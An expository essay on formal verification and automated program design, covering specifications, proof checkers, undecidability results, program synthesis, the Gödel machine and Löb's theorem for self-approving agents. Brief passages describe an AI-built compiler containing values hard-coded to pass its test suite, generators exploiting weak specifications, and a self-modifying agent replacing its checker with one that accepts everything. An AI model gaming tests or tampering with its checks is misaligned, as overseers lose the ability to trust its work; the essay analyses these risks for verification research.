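# Can self-designing software be proven reliable? Formal verification and the limits of automated program design

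## What self-designing software is, and what a proof about a program says

Self-designing software designs or helps design other software, sometimes including its own next version. The term covers long-established tools such as compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, as well as AI systems that write whole applications from a request in English. Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked logic, that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise written statement of what the program must do. Researchers have practised formal verification for decades, mostly on programs that people wrote by hand. The same techniques apply to programs written by other programs, but it becomes easier to lose track of exactly what someone has proved, about which part of the system, and on what assumptions.

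### What the software generates, and when

A compiler translates a complete program from one language into an equivalent program in another, normally machine code, before anyone runs it. It determines how the processor will carry out what the human author has already specified. Code generators do similar work from shorter inputs, such as turning a description of a file format into a program that reads such files. Many compilers also compile their own source code, so each release builds the next.

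A program synthesiser starts from a specification of the desired result and searches for a program that produces it, choosing the algorithm itself. An AI coding agent usually starts from less, a request in ordinary language that leaves most of the program's behaviour open. The agent is an AI model with access to files, a compiler and a set of tests. It works through the task in many steps and guesses what the request leaves out. Two runs on the same request can produce different programs.

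Compilers, synthesisers and coding agents normally finish their work before the new program starts, but other systems redesign themselves while running. In *Self-Designing Software*, Porter, Faulkner Rainford and Rodrigues-Filho (2025) treat a running system as "an active member of its own design team". Their group at Lancaster University builds software that assembles itself from interchangeable parts and swaps them as conditions change. A self-modifying agent edits its own code and then runs the edited version. Usually the agent's AI model stays the same, while the program around it (the instructions, the tools, the order in which the agent tries things) changes.

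The boundaries of self-designing software are loose. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to figures from the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. Claude Code therefore largely writes its own next version, though people are involved between versions.

Coding agents have also made the question pressing. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing says that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure is self-reported, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution", which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also warns investors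 that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics, according to the same article. The share is probably much lower elsewhere. Fortune cites a study in the journal *Science* that put it at about 29% for Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub. But the problem does not depend on the exact percentage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and a reviewer who cannot keep up needs another reason to trust the code.

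### Precondition, postcondition, and a bad sorting program

A specification for a piece of code consists of a precondition, which states what must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. For example, a person can find a name in a printed directory by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating the process with the other half. The precondition is that the entries are in alphabetical order. If the entries are shuffled, the method may miss a name that is there, but this is not a fault in the method because the user violated the precondition.

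Computer scientists write the whole claim as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds and the code C runs to its end, then Q holds afterwards. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies {P} C {Q} for any Q. This reading is called partial correctness, and total correctness also requires C to finish.

Suppose now that somebody wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes as the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". In symbols, for the output list *out*:

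for all positions i < j in *out*: out[i] ≤ out[j]

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no pair of positions that could break the rule. A proof checker that accepts a proof of this is working correctly. The problem is that the specification doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which is also part of what people mean by sorting.

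The missing clause is that the output holds the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

for every number v: count(v, *out*) = count(v, *in*)

Given the list [3, 1, 2], the program returns the empty list. The number 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output, so the program violates the new clause. A single failure refutes a claim about all inputs, even though the program is still right on one input, the empty list. The clause also needs to count occurrences. If it required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program that turned [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would pass despite losing one of the 2s.

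Theorems about real software need the same kind of reading. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, describes a theorem about zlib, a widely used compression library. An AI agent rewrote zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original data, at every compression level. The theorem has a precondition that the data must be smaller than 1024³ bytes, roughly a gigabyte. De Moura says this limit comes from the way the agent built its proof, and he expects such limits to disappear, but for now the theorem doesn't cover larger files. The postcondition doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original or readable by any other program. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Some of the evidence that the Lean version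 does zlib's job therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the library's existing test suite, which it passed.

### Proofs and tests

A test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover every input without trying each one, because it is based on how the program works.

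Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers from its input one at a time and puts each into the output list just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The output starts empty, so it is in ascending order. Each insertion keeps it in ascending order, because everything to the left of the new number is at most as large and everything to the right is larger. Each insertion also adds only the number just taken from the input. So both clauses of the sorting specification hold when the input runs out, and the argument covers lists of every length.

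Tests have a further weakness when an AI model generates the program, because the code may be tailored to the tests themselves. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks. It can compile the Linux operating system, but he writes that it contains fixed values put there to satisfy the test suite. His conclusion that a proof "cannot be gamed" seems too strong. The program that returns an empty list games a proof by satisfying a weak specification on every input, and a generator that optimises for acceptance could well find it. A proof does rule out a program that meets the specification on the inputs somebody thought to try and breaks it on others. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, but he thinks it will remain difficult to know whether the proved properties are the ones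 people cared about.

Tests still have one advantage over proofs. A test runs the actual program on a real processor and operating system, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program. A test may therefore reveal an error in that description that the proof will miss.

Many verification projects try to prove something weaker than either clause of the sorting specification, namely that the program never crashes through errors such as dividing by zero or reading memory outside its own region. This is attractive because nobody has to write a specification. The rules come with the programming language and are the same for a computer game as for a pacemaker. The empty-list program obeys all of them, and so can a banking program that always credits the wrong account. Proving that a program does the right thing (functional correctness) requires a specification for that particular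 program, and someone who understands the program's purpose has to write it, or at least read it.

A functionally correct program can still leak secrets through its running time. De Moura imagines an AI model rewriting an encryption library so that every answer is right, but one branch in the code depends on bits of the secret key. The running time then varies with the key, and an attacker who measures it can learn something about the key. No postcondition about outputs rules this out, so running time needs a separate specification and proof.

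### How the tools check a proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user defines the program and states the theorem in a formal language, then builds the proof in steps. At each step the tool displays the remaining goal and the facts available to prove it. A command such as "argue by induction on the length of the list" replaces the goal with simpler ones, and the user, or an AI model, continues until no goals remain. These commands can be elaborate and even faulty without much harm, because they only assemble a candidate proof. A small separate component, the kernel, checks every inference in the candidate and accepts the proof only if they all follow the rules of the logic. According to De Moura, such a kernel needs a few thousand lines of code.

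The arrangement suits AI models well. As Kleppmann observes, it does not matter if the model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. His argument depends on the checker being sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim. A checker is itself software, and people can be wrong about whether it is sound.

A solver-based verifier such as Dafny or Verus spares the user most of the steps. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the code and adds an invariant to each loop, that is, a condition that holds on every pass. From these the tool derives a set of logical formulas whose truth would guarantee the postcondition, and it passes them to an automatic solver, which searches for values that make one of them false. Take a function for the absolute value of x, which returns −x if x < 0 and returns x otherwise, with the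 postcondition that the result is at least 0. The tool derives two formulas:

if x < 0, then −x ≥ 0

if x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0

No whole number makes either formula false, so the solver reports success. If it had found such a number, it would have given the programmer a counterexample. On hard formulas, the solver may run out of time before reaching an answer.

The proof in this example is about whole numbers, but Java's standard integers occupy 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest of them gives the same negative number back, because its positive counterpart does not fit. The same function in Java can therefore return a negative result, even though the proof is valid. A verifier catches this only if its formulas describe 32-bit arithmetic.

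De Moura objects to solvers on other grounds. He argues that they give an AI model only a pass or fail, which it can't learn from, and that a proof that passes today may fail after a solver update or a harmless rewording of the specification. His essay is partly a case for Lean, though he also co-wrote Z3, the solver that Dafny and Verus mostly rely on. The complaint about pass or fail looks overstated, since these tools usually report which condition they could not establish. The instability does create extra work, but it does not make an accepted proof false.

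The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean, but that the proof itself does not cover. It includes the specification, because no checker can discover that "ascending order" was only half of what was wanted. It also includes the checker, which in a proof assistant is chiefly the kernel. In a solver-based verifier, the checker is the solver together with the program that derives the formulas, which is far more code. The trusted base also includes the description of the programming language, where the error in the absolute-value function arose, and the compiler, operating system and processor. Often it includes facts that the proof takes as axioms, or library code that nobody has proved correct. Experts cannot eliminate the trusted base, but they can shrink it by proving parts of it correct, as was done for the C compiler CompCert.

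### Proving the generator or checking what it produces

Suppose a generator G receives a request s and produces a program p. One way to get a guarantee about p is to prove the generator, once:

for every request s: if G(s) = p, then p meets the specification that s expresses

The alternative is to leave G unproved and put every program it produces through a checker. The program may come with a certificate c, evidence such as a proof that the checker can test. What has to be true is then a statement about the checker:

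for every program p, certificate c and specification S: if the checker accepts p, c and S, then p meets S

This statement does not mention the generator G, so G is not part of the trusted base. It can be a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands, and its makers can replace it without affecting the guarantee. However, every new program needs its own evidence, and somebody has to supply S each time. A rejection also leaves the user without an accepted program, and a sound checker does not guarantee that G will ever produce one.

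Proving the generator correct moves the work to the beginning. Once a compiler has been proved correct, its users can compile programs without any further proofs. But the people who do the proving need an exact account of how G works and what its requests mean, and they have to repair the proof when G changes. Compiler writers can have such an account because a programming language can be defined precisely. A request in English has no precise definition, so for a coding agent that takes such requests, nobody can even state the theorem until someone has translated the request into logic. It is also difficult to prove anything about the AI model itself.

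Checking the output also requires that the generator be unable to tamper with the checker. De Moura wants the generator and checker to come from different vendors. Tampering is harder to prevent with a self-modifying agent, because the agent may be able to edit the checker. If it installs a checker that accepts everything, it will pass every later check. Its designers can put the checker where the agent cannot reach it, or they can let the agent replace the checker if it first proves the replacement sound. With the second option, they must work out what the old checker can prove about the new one.

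## Theorems on checking and generating programs automatically

A checker that tests certificates is useful only if someone supplies the certificates. No checker can decide without them, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from two theorems from the early days of computer science, which people often take to rule out much more than they do.

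### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm does this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose somebody has written a function halts(p, x) that always finishes, returning "yes" if program p finishes on input x and "no" if it does not. Then anyone can write a short program g that takes the text of a program as its input:

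g(p): if halts(p, p) = "yes", loop forever; otherwise stop

Suppose g runs on its own text. If halts(g, g) returns "yes", g loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If it returns "no", g stops, so the answer was also wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how halts works, so no such function can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

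Correct sorting is such a property. Suppose a function sorts(p) could always tell whether p is a correct sorting program. To find out whether some program a halts on input i, write a new program t:

t(list): simulate a on input i and discard the result; then return the list in sorted order, using insertion sort

If a halts on i, then t sorts every list, perhaps after a long delay. If a does not halt on i, then t never returns anything. So sorts(t) is "yes" exactly when a halts on i, and sorts would solve the halting problem without anyone having to run t.

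Partial correctness, under which a program that never finishes counts as correct, is also undecidable. If the last step of t is changed to return a wrong answer, t is partially correct exactly when program a runs forever. If the last step divides by zero instead, the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they are free of crashes.

### Proving one program at a time

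Both theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every program, but neither implies that any particular program is beyond proof. For example, the directory search from the previous section always finishes, because each pass leaves fewer entries to search, and a whole number that keeps falling cannot stay above zero forever. A person can find this argument, and so can a tool that looks for a quantity that shrinks on every pass.

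Tools that check whether a program terminates can return a third answer, "unknown". As Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko restate the problem in *Proving Program Termination*, a tool must answer in finite time, and if it reports that a program always finishes or that it could run forever, the report must be correct. The prover T2 works on this basis and can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return. A tool that always returned "unknown" would also meet the definition, so a tool's usefulness depends on how often it gives a definite answer for the programs people actually write, and no theorem determines that.

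Researchers have settled the halting question for a limited class of programs. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of states. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that set out to prove that if a five-state machine starting on a blank tape has not stopped after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. This required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaborators wrote programs that returned "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown", each designed to detect one pattern of endless behaviour, and in July 2024 they completed a proof in Coq (now Rocq). According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine halts by converting it to a standard form and looking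 it up in a list. This doesn't contradict Turing, because the list covers only machines with five states.

Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting problem is in principle decidable for them, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. A machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. But a million bits of memory, a tiny amount today, have 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Checking every state is feasible for small circuits and protocols but not for a whole application.

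Checking a certificate is much easier. A proof is valid if every step follows the rules, which depends only on the proof's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply. The kernel of a proof assistant checks the steps and finishes. However, it must reject a correct program that comes without a proof.

### Why a generator has an easier task

Rice's theorem is so strong because the checker it rules out would have to handle every program, including contrived ones. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and sorts its input only after finding one. The program sorts correctly if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is false. A universal checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge this program. But a generator asked for a sorting program can write insertion sort, which has already been proven correct.

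The generator can therefore restrict itself to programs it can prove correct. For example, it can use only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, so that every program it writes finishes. Rocq similarly rejects a recursive function written by a person unless it can verify that the function will finish. Such rules exclude some correct programs, perhaps including the fastest one. This is often acceptable, because someone who wants to sort a list needs one good program and doesn't need to know whether all the others are correct.

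In principle, a generator could go through all possible pairs of a program and a proof, shortest first, and give each pair to the checker. If any program has a proof that it meets the specification, this method eventually finds one. Otherwise the search goes on forever, and in general the generator cannot tell which case it is in. Some specifications cannot be met by any program. Turing showed that this is true of "Return 'yes' if p halts on x and 'no' otherwise", even though that specification is precise. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there may also be correct programs that the chosen logic cannot prove correct. Because of these limits, a generator will sometimes fail to deliver a program, but it never has to deliver a wrong one.

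### Church's problem and the cost of a complete answer

An even better generator would always finish, either by producing a correct program or by reporting that none exists. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of building one for reactive programs, which read an input and produce an output in every round and never stop. Lifts, traffic lights and the circuits that allocate access to a computer's memory need such programs. Church asked for an algorithm that takes a specification in logic and constructs a program with finite memory that satisfies the specification for every possible stream of inputs.

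*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game. The environment chooses the inputs and the program chooses the outputs. The program wins if the resulting endless sequence satisfies the specification. A winning strategy serves as the program because it determines what to output after any inputs so far. Since the inputs and outputs come from finite sets, an algorithm can work out which side wins. Rabin found another proof soon afterwards.

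For this class of programs, then, a fully automatic designer with a complete guarantee does exist. However, the cost of the early algorithms grew as a tower of exponents with no fixed height. Researchers later turned to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for describing programs in 1977. In LTL, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". For a circuit that shares one connection between two devices, with requests r₁ and r₂ and grants g₁ and g₂, a specification might be:

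G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

G (r₁ → F g₁) and G (r₂ → F g₂)

The first line forbids granting the connection to both devices at once, and the second requires every request to lead to a grant. A circuit that alternates grants between the devices, whether or not they request them, satisfies both. But if the designer also requires that a device receive a grant only while it is requesting one, the specification has no solution. If both devices make a request at the same moment and never request again, the circuit can serve only one of them. Adding the assumption that a device keeps up its request until it gets the grant resolves the conflict. A synthesis tool finds such conflicts before anyone writes code, so it is useful even when it produces no program.

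In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. An algorithm exists whose running time grows roughly like 2^(2^n) with the length n of the specification, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the worst specifications. For n = 5 this is about 4 billion, and for n = 10 it has 309 digits. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, explains where the two exponents come from. The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton that may guess what comes next, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. A real circuit has to act on what has already happened, so the algorithm must remove the guessing, and the automaton may grow exponentially again.

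Pnueli says the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. That was something of an overreaction to a worst case, because many useful specifications are much easier. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study a restricted form known as GR(1):

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means that p holds again and again, forever. The left side of the formula lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system guarantees if those assumptions hold. "Every request leads to a grant" fits this form because it is equivalent to saying that moments with no unanswered request keep recurring forever. The algorithm needs at most on the order of m·n·N² steps, where N is the number of states of the design and each step processes whole sets of states together. However, N can grow exponentially with the number of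 signals. Bloem and colleagues used the method on a buffer design from IBM and on the arbiter of a widely used bus, the kind of circuit in the example above. They describe both as small but realistic industrial modules.

*Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024) lists several other tractable fragments that researchers have investigated, including one that limits how far into the future a requirement can reach. Another approach is to accept only small programs as solutions. Running time may not be the main obstacle, though. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) attributes the technique's limited use mostly to the difficulty of writing specifications, especially complete ones. That seems right, since a circuit that grants turns nobody wanted easily satisfied the specification above.

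### Several programs that must cooperate

All this assumes a single program that receives every input. In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner showed that the problem is undecidable for distributed systems, in which several components each receive only part of the input. This is true even with two components, if each receives an input hidden from the other and they cannot communicate.

The proof turns the halting problem into a synthesis problem, as *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) notes when adapting it. Roughly, the specification requires both components to output successive snapshots of a Turing machine's computation, while the environment separately controls when each component moves on to its next snapshot. The snapshots must be identical when the components are at the same step, and when one component is a step ahead, its snapshot must follow from the other's by one legal move. Neither component can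 see how far the other has got, so both can be sure of meeting the specification only by outputting the true computation. If the specification also requires a halting snapshot to appear eventually, two components can meet it exactly when the machine halts.

Finkbeiner and Schewe later showed that synthesis is decidable exactly for arrangements without an information fork. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes a fork as an arrangement where information flows from the environment to two components, and what each receives is hidden from the other. Synthesis is therefore decidable for a pipeline, where only the first component receives outside input and each passes messages to the next. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) shows that synthesis is also decidable for hierarchies in a different model, where components exchange information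 whenever they synchronise, but each level of the hierarchy adds another exponent to the running time.

Letting components communicate does not always make synthesis decidable. Bollig and colleagues study two components that exchange messages in rounds over unreliable links. At least one message arrives in every round, and a message may contain everything its sender has seen so far. Synthesis from LTL is still undecidable, because a sender may be unable to determine whether its latest message arrived. They have also checked the undecidability result in Lean, and they prove that limits on message loss make synthesis decidable exactly when the components can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded time. This is a reason to provide reliable communication before trying to automate the design of a distributed system.

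As before, undecidability means that no tool can handle every arrangement and specification, either producing a design or reporting that none exists. A tool may well succeed on a particular one. Bounded synthesis fixes the size of each component, searches for a solution of that size, and tries a larger size if it finds none. If no solution exists, the search may never end.

### Learning from counterexamples

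Church's problem concerns finite sets of inputs and outputs. For functions on whole numbers, where there are infinitely many inputs, a common method is counterexample-guided synthesis. It alternates between a search that proposes programs and a verifier that tries to refute them. Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, demonstrate it on a function f that returns the maximum of two whole numbers. The specification is that for all x and y:

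f(x, y) ≥ x and f(x, y) ≥ y and (f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y)

Without the last clause, a program that returned the maximum plus one would pass. The search starts with the simplest expressions and no examples. Each time the verifier refutes a candidate, it returns an input on which the candidate fails. The search then proposes only candidates that are correct on every input collected so far.

| Candidate | Inputs it already gets right | Verifier's answer |
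|---|---|---|
| x | none collected yet | fails on (0, 1): returns 0, should be 1 |
| y | (0, 1) | fails on (1, 0): returns 0, should be 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | fails on (0, 0): returns 1, should be 0 |
| x + y | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | fails on (1, 1): returns 2, should be 1 |
| if x ≥ y then x else y | all four | proved for all whole numbers |

(The solver wrote the last program the other way round, as "if x ≤ y then y else x".) The proof has two cases. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, which is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. If x < y, it returns y, and the same three clauses hold.

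The examples only reduce the work of the search. In this run, the search tried about 200 expressions but sent only five to the verifier. When two expressions gave the same results on all examples so far, it kept only one of them to build larger expressions. The guarantee comes entirely from the last check, so the search is not part of the trusted base.

### The search space

Alur and colleagues call the general problem syntax-guided synthesis. The user supplies a specification, a background theory such as integer arithmetic, and a grammar that defines which expressions the search may use. The grammar narrows the search and can also express requirements that a specification of behaviour cannot, such as multiplying two small matrices using only seven multiplications.

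A grammar can also exclude every solution. For example, no expression built only from x, y, 0, 1 and addition computes the maximum of x and y. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) shows that the four inputs in the table are enough to prove this. Every expression in the grammar has the form ax + by + c. To be right on (0, 0) it needs c = 0, on (0, 1) it needs b = 1, and on (1, 0) it needs a = 1. That leaves x + y, which gives 2 on (1, 1) instead of 1. A search that tries expressions one by one never discovers that there is no solution, because there is always a longer expression to try. Hu and colleagues built a tool that proved 59 of 132 test problems unsolvable, where the existing solvers ran out of time.

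No tool can solve every program synthesis problem. In *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?*, Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues (2015) give an algorithm for theories with a fixed, finite set of values, but they prove the problem undecidable even for a very simple theory in which programs can join strings of bits. According to *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020), for some problems that have no solution, the counterexample method can never show that none exists, because it relies on finite sets of examples.

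In practice, the size of the search space becomes a problem long before undecidability does. The small grammar above generates 14,336 different expressions that combine five symbols, each of them x, y, 0 or 1, and about 5 billion that combine ten. Many of these are equivalent, such as x + y and y + x, and a good solver discards the duplicates, but the number of expressions grows faster in richer grammars. Alur and colleagues tested three early solvers on a function that finds the position of an element in a sorted list of fixed length. None of them could solve the problem for lists longer than four within the five-minute limit, and a more heavily optimised system reached seven. In every case the difficulty came from the number of possible functions rather than from checking each candidate.

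Those solvers were prototypes, and later ones are much better, but a program of a few hundred lines is still far beyond any search that tries expressions in order of size. Finding longer programs requires better guesses about where to look. Alur and colleagues point out that proposing candidates, which is half of the method, lends itself to machine learning.

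## Theorems on a program that approves its own successor

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for when to run the new version. The most cautious rule is to switch only after proving that the new version is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, designed a program of this kind in 2003. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what such a program can prove about a successor that also acts on proofs. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this limit. Each has a drawback, and one has worked in practice.

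### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs about the computer itself. Its axioms describe what each hardware instruction does to the memory, which events bring rewards or costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the exact text of both programs. Including the text is not circular, because a program can contain code that prints its own text. Another axiom defines the utility u, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

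The searcher tries out small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something just read from the machine's memory, so an invalid step cannot get in. They can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The machine runs the candidate once a proof ends in a line of this form, for some moment t shortly ahead:

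u(switch to the candidate at t) > u(keep the present software at t)

The candidate may replace anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. A new utility function has to be better according to the old one, so the machine cannot adopt one just because it assigns enormous rewards for nothing. If the best policy is to press the same lever forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

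Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the present software. A machine that keeps it also keeps searching, so this utility already includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now has higher utility than waiting.

This claim is weaker than its name suggests. It compares the candidate only with what this searcher, working from these axioms, would go on to find. A much better program may exist that the search would take too long to reach. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, but its conclusion is guaranteed only if they are true. If the axioms wrongly state that some event brings a reward, they may still be consistent, and the machine could then prove that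 a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out. The trusted base therefore includes all the axioms about the hardware and the environment.

### Why the Gödel machine stayed on paper

Nobody appears to have built a practical Gödel machine in full, partly because the search for proofs can take so long. Schmidhuber gives each proof-building program w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every program with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. He proves that this finds a proof at most a constant factor more slowly than the best program for the job, but the constant is 1/P(w). For a program of 100 random bits, which is less than 13 characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the searcher could take about 40 trillion years to reach that program.

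The other reason is that the theorem itself is hard to prove. To show that a rewrite raises expected reward over the machine's whole life, a proof has to cover everything the machine might encounter and every later rewrite, whether or not it makes this one now. Some cases are easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change, and a proof can show this without calculating the expected reward in either case. Most changes that a programmer would call improvements, such as a better way of recognising faces, have no such proof, because nobody can write down the axioms about faces. Schmidhuber replies, rightly, that people also struggle with hard proofs, but people usually change software without proving that the change is an improvement. He leaves open which generally useful theorems the designers should add as axioms so that the machine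 doesn't have to prove them from scratch. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent self-modifying agent, tests each new version instead of requiring a proof.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference like those a proof assistant uses. Proofs are strings of symbols that can be encoded as numbers, so a theory that includes basic arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. The formula □P stands for the statement "T proves P".

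By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), if T is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then T cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□(0 = 1).

Löb's theorem, from 1955, says:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

The statement □P → P says that if T proves P, then P is true. It looks like something that any reasonable theory should accept about itself. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for statements P that T can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

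1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Let T′ be the theory T with ¬P as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves ¬□P, because □P would give P, which contradicts the new axiom.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding ¬P to T cannot cause a contradiction. T′ can follow this argument too, so from ¬□P it proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. So T′ is inconsistent. This means that ¬P leads to a contradiction in T, and therefore T proves P.

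The theorem matters only when someone wants to approve T-proofs before seeing them. Existing proofs can still be checked, and anyone who has a T-proof of P can copy it out to prove P directly in T.

### Approving a successor that acts on proofs

A program that designs its successor often needs to do this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study the problem in a simple model, which they developed partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of a very similar agent, which approves another, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor.

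In the model, a parent and its child share a goal G and a theory T. Each of them takes an action only after finding a T-proof that the action leads to G. The parent has to decide whether building the child leads to G, and it reasons as follows:

1. The child will take an action b only if it finds a T-proof of "b leads to G". The parent can verify this by reading the child's code.
2. So if the child takes action b, the parent knows □(b leads to G).
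3. The parent needs to know that b really does lead to G. It therefore needs □(b leads to G) → (b leads to G).
4. The parent does not know which action the child will choose, so it needs this for every possible b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "b leads to G" for every b.

If the goal is to keep a set of files intact, T would now prove that erasing the disk keeps them intact. A theory that distinguishes good actions from bad ones therefore can't supply what step 3 requires, and the parent fails to approve even an exact copy of itself. If the parent tried to accept T-proofs of any statement, the case where P is "0 = 1" would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything.

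Step 4 matters because if the parent could list the child's actions beforehand, it could prove each of them safe and would never need to rely on the child's proofs. But a better successor is useful largely because it finds actions that its predecessor did not. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this kind of reasoning about a more capable successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They focus on successors far more intelligent than the program that approves them.

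Requiring a safety proof with every modification does not solve the problem, because the agents in the model already follow this rule. The parent cannot approve the child because the child's safety depends on proofs that the child has yet to find. The limited memory and time of real programs do not help either, because Löb's theorem also has a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

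The missing inference would also allow a program to put off its task forever. Suppose a program must eventually press a button. Each day's version may either press the button or leave the task to the next day's version, but it may leave the task only after proving that some version will eventually press the button. If today's version could assume that tomorrow's proofs are correct, it could argue that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a correct proof that some version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so today's version can leave the task. If every version uses this argument, none of them ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

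Löb's theorem is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only rewrites the Gödel machine has proved to be useful. But it makes some of those proofs harder to find, since a rewritten machine will keep acting on proofs, and the original cannot assume that they are all correct. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and he argues that people could do no better. This seems wrong for exact copies. A person who believes that T proves only true statements, an assumption T lacks, can conclude at once that a copy is as reliable as the original.

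Löb's theorem can also help prove that two programs will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so □P → P holds, and T can verify this from their code. By Löb's theorem, T proves P. With a high enough limit on proof length, the programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

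### Theories that get weaker, and axioms that get stronger

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a child that acts on T₉₉-proofs, because the axioms of T₁₀₀ supply what step 3 requires. Löb's theorem does not apply, since the two theories are different. But after a hundred generations, the descendant reasons in T₀ and can't approve a child that acts on T₀-proofs. If the first parent reasons in all the theories Tₙ combined, it can choose any n for its child, but the number of generations is still finite.

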